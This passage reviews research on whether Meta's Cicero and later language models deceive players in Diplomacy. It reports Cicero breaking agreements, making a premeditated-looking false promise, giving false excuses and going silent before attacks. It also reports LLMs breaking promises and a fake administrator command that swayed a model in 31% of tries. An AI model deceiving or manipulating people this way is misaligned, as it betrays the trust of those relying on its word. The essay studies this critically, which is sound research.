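Games between copies of Cicero can't show how its messages affect people, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which two to four humans played and Cicero filled the other seats. The players knew AI was taking part, had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, and guessed which opponents were human. Before each negotiation, they entered their planned moves. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or false.

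Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. Better evidence of its skill is that it finished with more supply centres on average than the humans did with each of the seven powers. With Austria it averaged 7.9 to the humans' 1.0, though with Italy only 4.1 to their 3.9.

To find broken commitments, the researchers trained software to turn English sentences into game actions. If a is an action that a player promises or agrees to take, and A is the set of orders that player finally gives, then

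BC(a, A) = 1 if a is not in A, and 0 if it is.

The formula ignores the reason, so a late change of mind counts the same as a planned betrayal.

They measured persuasion similarly. A suggestion succeeded if the recipient's final orders included the suggested action but their plan before the negotiation did not.

| | Human to human | Human to Cicero | Cicero to human | Cicero to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
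| Messages with a detected broken commitment | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Messages the sender marked as lies | 2.0% | 5.3% | no data | no data |
| Messages the recipient took for lies | 7.1% | no data | 14.4% | no data |
| Suggestions that succeeded | 21.1% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues report people's lies to each other and to Cicero as 0.6 and 3.7 per cent of all human messages, a roughly sixfold difference. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other, so the table gives lies as a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient. By that measure, people lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as to each other.

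The difference in broken commitments is uncertain. In a sample of 4,792 messages, experts confirmed only 20 of the 39 broken commitments the software had flagged, and found eight it had missed. The false alarms made up 0.4 per cent of the messages, which is large compared with the reported rates of 0.8 and 1.5 per cent. The software also missed promises that didn't mention particular moves, such as an offer of a long-term alliance.

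People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, even though the software found fewer broken commitments in its messages. Their suspicions were a poor guide to actual lies. In messages between humans, 162 were suspected of being lies and 45 were admitted to be lies by their senders, but only five were both. Cicero's incoherence may have made it seem dishonest. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that over a whole game its messages were "garbage" and did not reflect what it was doing. His second claim is hard to reconcile with the low rate of broken commitments, unless most of the mismatch was in vaguer talk that the software could not check.

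The software was more reliable for persuasion, where 81 per cent of its detections were correct. Humans persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. Part of this gap may come from Cicero's design, since it proposes actions it already expects the other player to consider. If the player was planning the move anyway, the suggestion doesn't count as persuasion, even if it helped the players coordinate. People may also have discounted advice from an opponent they thought was a machine, which the league players had no reason to do.

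Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that people could reliably identify Cicero. They used the F-score, which combines the share of a player's "AI" guesses that were right with the share of AIs that the player found. It rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, which suggests that players learned something as they played. But the final score alone is weak evidence that they could tell Cicero from a person. If the researchers calculated the F-score as described here, a person playing with two other humans and four Ciceros would score 0.80 by calling every other player an AI.

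In a survey with 42 responses, 17 per cent agreed that the AI players communicated transparently and 45 per cent agreed that the humans did. About half disagreed that they could make plans with the AIs. These answers contrast with Meta's claim that people often preferred to work with Cicero, though the league players thought Cicero was a person.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* tested Cicero's moves and messages separately by using it as an adviser. In twelve games with 41 players, the researchers randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither on each turn. Suggested moves were associated with slightly better results, and suggested messages alone with worse ones. Players who received both did best, so the messages may have been useful mainly to people who also had the plan behind them. Beginners accepted 33 per cent of the suggested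 moves but only 6 per cent of the suggested messages.

Cicero could strike bargains. In one exchange Meta published, it played Germany and asked France to give back Munich and leave Holland alone. France wanted Liverpool in return, and a promise that Cicero would not attack London. Cicero accepted, and France agreed to withdraw. Its messages could also limit the damage after a hostile move. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that after ignoring an ally's message, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen it in time. The excuse was untrue, but players often accepted it and went on cooperating.

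A more direct test would have Cicero play people who don't know about it and send them only empty pleasantries. For future work, Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a related experiment in which Cicero could tell people only about moves. The existing evidence supports calling Cicero an excellent tactician that negotiated well enough for people to cooperate with it, but not a master negotiator. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn's orders, not relationships over the rest of the game. It also had little control over when to ask a question, reveal information or explain a move, all of which good human negotiators do deliberately.

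## Whether Cicero deceived, and how newer language models behave

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further in 2022, saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". Park, Goldstein and colleagues rejected both claims after reading transcripts of Cicero's games. They called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey that the journal *Patterns* published the following year.

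Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals, as long as it regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. Under this definition, Cicero could deceive people without lying to them, because lying in the narrow sense depends on what the speaker believes.

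### The promise about the North Sea

The most serious example comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England seemed reassured, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated. In their view, a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it promised to defend England.

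That would be a good argument about a person, but Cicero made a new plan whenever it sent or received a message, so the order of the messages doesn't show which plan it had when it made the promise. It might have dropped the attack while talking to England and returned to it afterwards. Two reversals in such a short time seem unlikely, though, and Cicero's design suggests better explanations.

The promise may have been about a later turn. Cicero had no real plan for later turns and filled them in with a model of what people usually do. The promise was also conditional, but an intent is a list of orders and cannot express a condition such as "if anyone invades".

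Alternatively, Cicero may have been planning the attack while its language model failed to write a message that matched. Bakhtin and colleagues report that people who are about to attack a neighbour rarely say so, so the model had few examples of honest messages paired with hostile plans. In testing, the filter meant to catch contradictions missed about a third of them. The filter for strategic value may have made the problem worse, because it favoured messages likely to help Cicero's planned orders succeed, and an attack on England is more likely to succeed if England feels safe.

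Under either explanation, no part of Cicero planned a false alliance in advance. The planner chose orders for the current turn, and the filters evaluated one message at a time. Park and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe Cicero as "planning in advance to build a fake alliance". England still ended up misinformed, and a filter that favors messages reassuring the victim comes close to fitting their definition of deception. To show that the promise was also a lie in the narrow sense, someone would have to look up the intent behind it. If that intent included the attack and the promise covered the same turn, Cicero stated the opposite of its own plan, which is as close to lying as such a program can come.

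Park and colleagues also misdescribe the training. They write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, and they treat its deceptions as learned despite this. Bakhtin and colleagues describe such training only for the intent model, which labelled the messages. The dialogue model learned from people's messages, including their lies. It could write a convincing false promise from the start, and its honesty depended on the plan it received with each message.

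### Broken agreements and invented excuses

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area between them free of units, and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Replanning easily explains both cases. A promise influenced Cicero's later choices only through its weak preference for orders that fitted the conversation, so a slightly better set of orders was enough to make it break the promise. Cicero broke its commitments in both cases, but whether it also lied depends on what it was planning when it made the agreements.

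When Russia asked for a reason, Cicero replied, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me." This may have been true, since Cicero predicted what other players would do. But Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over explanations, so the language model may have just produced what people tend to say after a stab.

Markus Zijlstra's recollections make Lewis's claim hard to defend as worded. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero "generally would not lie about what it was doing", but that it stopped writing to players once it had decided to stab them. Sometimes it stopped writing to an ally who had rejected its plan and suggested one that suited Cicero less. Any Diplomacy player would call a planned attack on an ally an intentional stab, even without a false promise beforehand. Lewis's claim is defensible only if it means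 that the team designed Cicero not to promise help while planning an attack, and even then the design sometimes failed.

One of Park and colleagues' examples has nothing to do with orders. Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered, "I am on the phone with my gf." Cicero's intents covered only moves, so this answer neither matched nor contradicted a plan. The language model had learned from people, who make such excuses, and the rules that Bakhtin and colleagues had added against off-topic messages evidently let it through. Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have won Cicero some trust by making it seem human, which is possible, but the exchange doesn't show that it did.

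Zijlstra remembers Cicero often apologizing falsely for not having seen an ally's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence, and recalls that it worked as long as Cicero didn't try it repeatedly on the same player. This is one person's memory, without a count, but a recurring falsehood that helps the speaker fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception better than a single remark about a girlfriend. The team's honesty measures couldn't have detected the apology either, because they compared messages with planned orders and the apology was about the past.

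### How much the examples prove

Park and colleagues chose a handful of the thousands of messages that Cicero sent in the league. These examples prove that Cicero misled people but not how often, so they can't support the statement that it "systematically betrayed its allies". Park and colleagues also credit its deceptions with helping it win game 438141, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But Cicero was also very good at choosing moves, and one game can't show how much each contributed to the win.

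Wongkamjan and colleagues, by contrast, counted fewer broken commitments in Cicero's messages to people than in people's messages to each other. But their software missed promises that named no particular moves, so it may have overlooked the non-aggression agreements that Park and colleagues complain about.

One can also reply that lying is part of the game. Bakhtin and colleagues call dishonesty "commonplace" in Diplomacy, and everyone in the league had chosen to play. This is a reasonable answer to the broken agreements, but it doesn't excuse Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend. The players had accepted that other people might lie to them about orders, and nobody had told them that one of their opponents was a program. The reply also doesn't address Park and colleagues' main worry, which is whether developers can promise that an AI will be honest. Cicero's makers tried to build an honest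 negotiator and said they had largely succeeded, but outsiders then found deceptions in the transcripts that the paper had not reported.

"Largely honest" is probably a fair description of Cicero's statements about the current turn's orders, but it is misleading as a description of how Cicero treated people, because Cicero also planned silences and made false excuses.

### General-purpose models take the board

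Cicero had a separate plan that researchers could compare with its messages, whereas a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes both the messages and the orders. In June 2025, Every, a technology newsletter and software company, set 18 of these models against each other in *AI Diplomacy*, seven to a game. Each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase, either privately or to everyone. Every's newsletter *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* mentions dozens of games, some lasting 36 hours.

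Every reported that the most successful models lied and betrayed their fellow players. It called OpenAI's o3 a schemer and wrote that Anthropic's Claude often opted "for peace over victory". DeepSeek's R1, which had not been prompted to make threats, told a rival, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." These are impressions from games that the makers watched hoping to see such behavior. The launch notice, Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, calls finding out whether a model could lie and betray "the cherry on top".

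*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of game into a controlled test. Its harness, the software that connects a model to the game, describes the board in text. For each unit, it lists the legal moves, neighbouring provinces, nearest enemy units and nearest supply centres to capture. Each model keeps a private diary and rates the other players on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. With this help, a fairly small model of 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) could finish games without special training, at about a dollar each.

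To compare 13 models, Duffy and colleagues had each play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ran until 1925 at the latest. The score was

last year alive + supply centres + (1925 − year of victory, for a winner).

If years count from 1900, as the published results imply, a France that survives to the end with ten centres scores 35, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 48. The twelve published scores range from 29.4 for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 41.2 for o3.

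Larger models generally did better, but not always. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 38.1, while a Qwen3 model with 235 billion scored 35.4. The scores correlated moderately (0.65) with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Since all six opponents were copies of one small model, the test mainly measures how well a model does against weak, similar players.

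Exchanging messages with other players may have held o3 back. The others kept rating it fairly well even when its forces were large, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. When they repeated the test without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points when messages were allowed (p = 0.79). This fits their suspicion, but finding a statistically significant lead in only one of the two settings isn't enough to show that messages caused the difference.

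### Checking promises against orders

Duffy and colleagues then measured how reliably four of the models kept their promises, using eight games for each. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out promises in France's messages and sorted them into defence (such as non-aggression), neutrality, offence (joint attacks) and support. When there were several possible promises, the researchers kept the one GPT-4o was most confident about. A second copy read the orders that followed and judged whether France had kept its word. Failing to act counted as breaking a promise, as did helping someone else's attack.

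On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises in a game and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent, with the other two models in between. The rates depended heavily on what the model had promised.

| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% |
| Defence | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |
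| Offence | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| Support | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as strategic, with models keeping promises that demand little of them and breaking those that would limit their options. Incompetence could produce much the same results. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write an order that exactly matches another player's move. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. The prompt listed the ways a model could support its own units but left it to work out how to support other players' units. Some of the broken support promises were probably failed attempts to help.

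The rates for neutrality and defence are harder to attribute to a lack of skill, since staying out of an ally's territory takes none. Kimi-K2 broke these promises more than twice as often as Gemini. It also made far more promises of joint attacks, which every model tended to break, but that accounts for little of the overall gap. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48 per cent of them at the rates in the table.

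The judging is less secure. Duffy and colleagues tested it by having GPT-4o rate 50 messages at three different settings for randomness. The three sets of ratings agreed 84 per cent of the time, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.5). This shows that GPT-4o was fairly consistent, but it doesn't show whether its ratings were correct.

None of these rates can be compared with Cicero's. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided Cicero's broken commitments by all its messages, most of which contain no promise, whereas Duffy and colleagues divided broken commitments by the number of promises.

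Kimi-K2 behaved very differently in two games. In one, it played France and demanded that Italy, played by Devstral-Small, pull back two armies, offering "peace with a secure Italian boot" in return. Italy complied, and about a year later in the game Kimi-K2 invaded it. In the other, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave up Constantinople to Russia, played by o3, for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. Russia then moved on Ankara, and by the end of the game Kimi-K2 was passing Russia intelligence about Italy. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 bullied weaker opponents and submitted to stronger ones. The difference in opponents may explain its behavior, but Kimi-K2 was also playing a different power in a worse position.

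### Prompts and scoring

Even the basic prompt set "world domination" as the goal and advised the model to "expand aggressively". Duffy and colleagues then made it more forceful in three steps, and the last version described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Holds fell from 58.9 to 24.1 per cent of Mistral-Small's orders, and Devstral-Small, playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine. Changes in the prompt can presumably also affect how often a model attacks its allies, so a ranking of models by honesty partly reflects how they respond to one particular prompt.

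Researchers also told models to lie in some of these experiments. In one test, Duffy and colleagues had a model play Turkey, which every other power considered an enemy, and told it which method to use to win them over: reasoning, apologising, lying, or appealing to empathy or fairness. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals, though lies succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. Inserting a fake administrator's command into the message succeeded 31 per cent of the time. These figures measure how easily Mistral-Small gives way, not how often a model lies when nobody has told it to.

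After each negotiation, the harness prompts the model to list the moves it has agreed to and say whether it intends to carry them out. The answers could help separate lies from changes of mind, but the GPT-4o judges received only the promises and the orders. The "betrayal rates" that Duffy and colleagues report therefore measure broken commitments, which may include changes of mind.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) does use private plans, in six games simpler than Diplomacy. In each of ten rounds, the models privately wrote down what they intended to do, announced an action to the others, and then acted. When they didn't do what they had announced, they had usually planned not to, and in the conditions with the most deception this was true more than 90 per cent of the time. By the narrow definition, the announcements they planned to break look like lies, provided that the private plan is a fair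 record of what the model was going to do.

The procedure may have encouraged this result, since having to write a secret plan before speaking gives a model an obvious chance to plan a deception. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such findings reflect the models or the procedure. They had copies of GPT-5.4 gather resources in a simulation where the agents could talk freely and the prompts did not mention deception or strategy. The agents' messages were deceptive 28.65 per cent of the time when all their goals were compatible and 21.65 per cent of the time when they were competing.

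It would be strange if agents misled each other most when they had least to gain. Measuring deception as a share of messages may partly explain such a result, because an agent with something to hide can lower its share of deceptive messages by saying less. Cicero would also appear less deceptive by this measure, since it tended to stop writing to the players it was about to attack.
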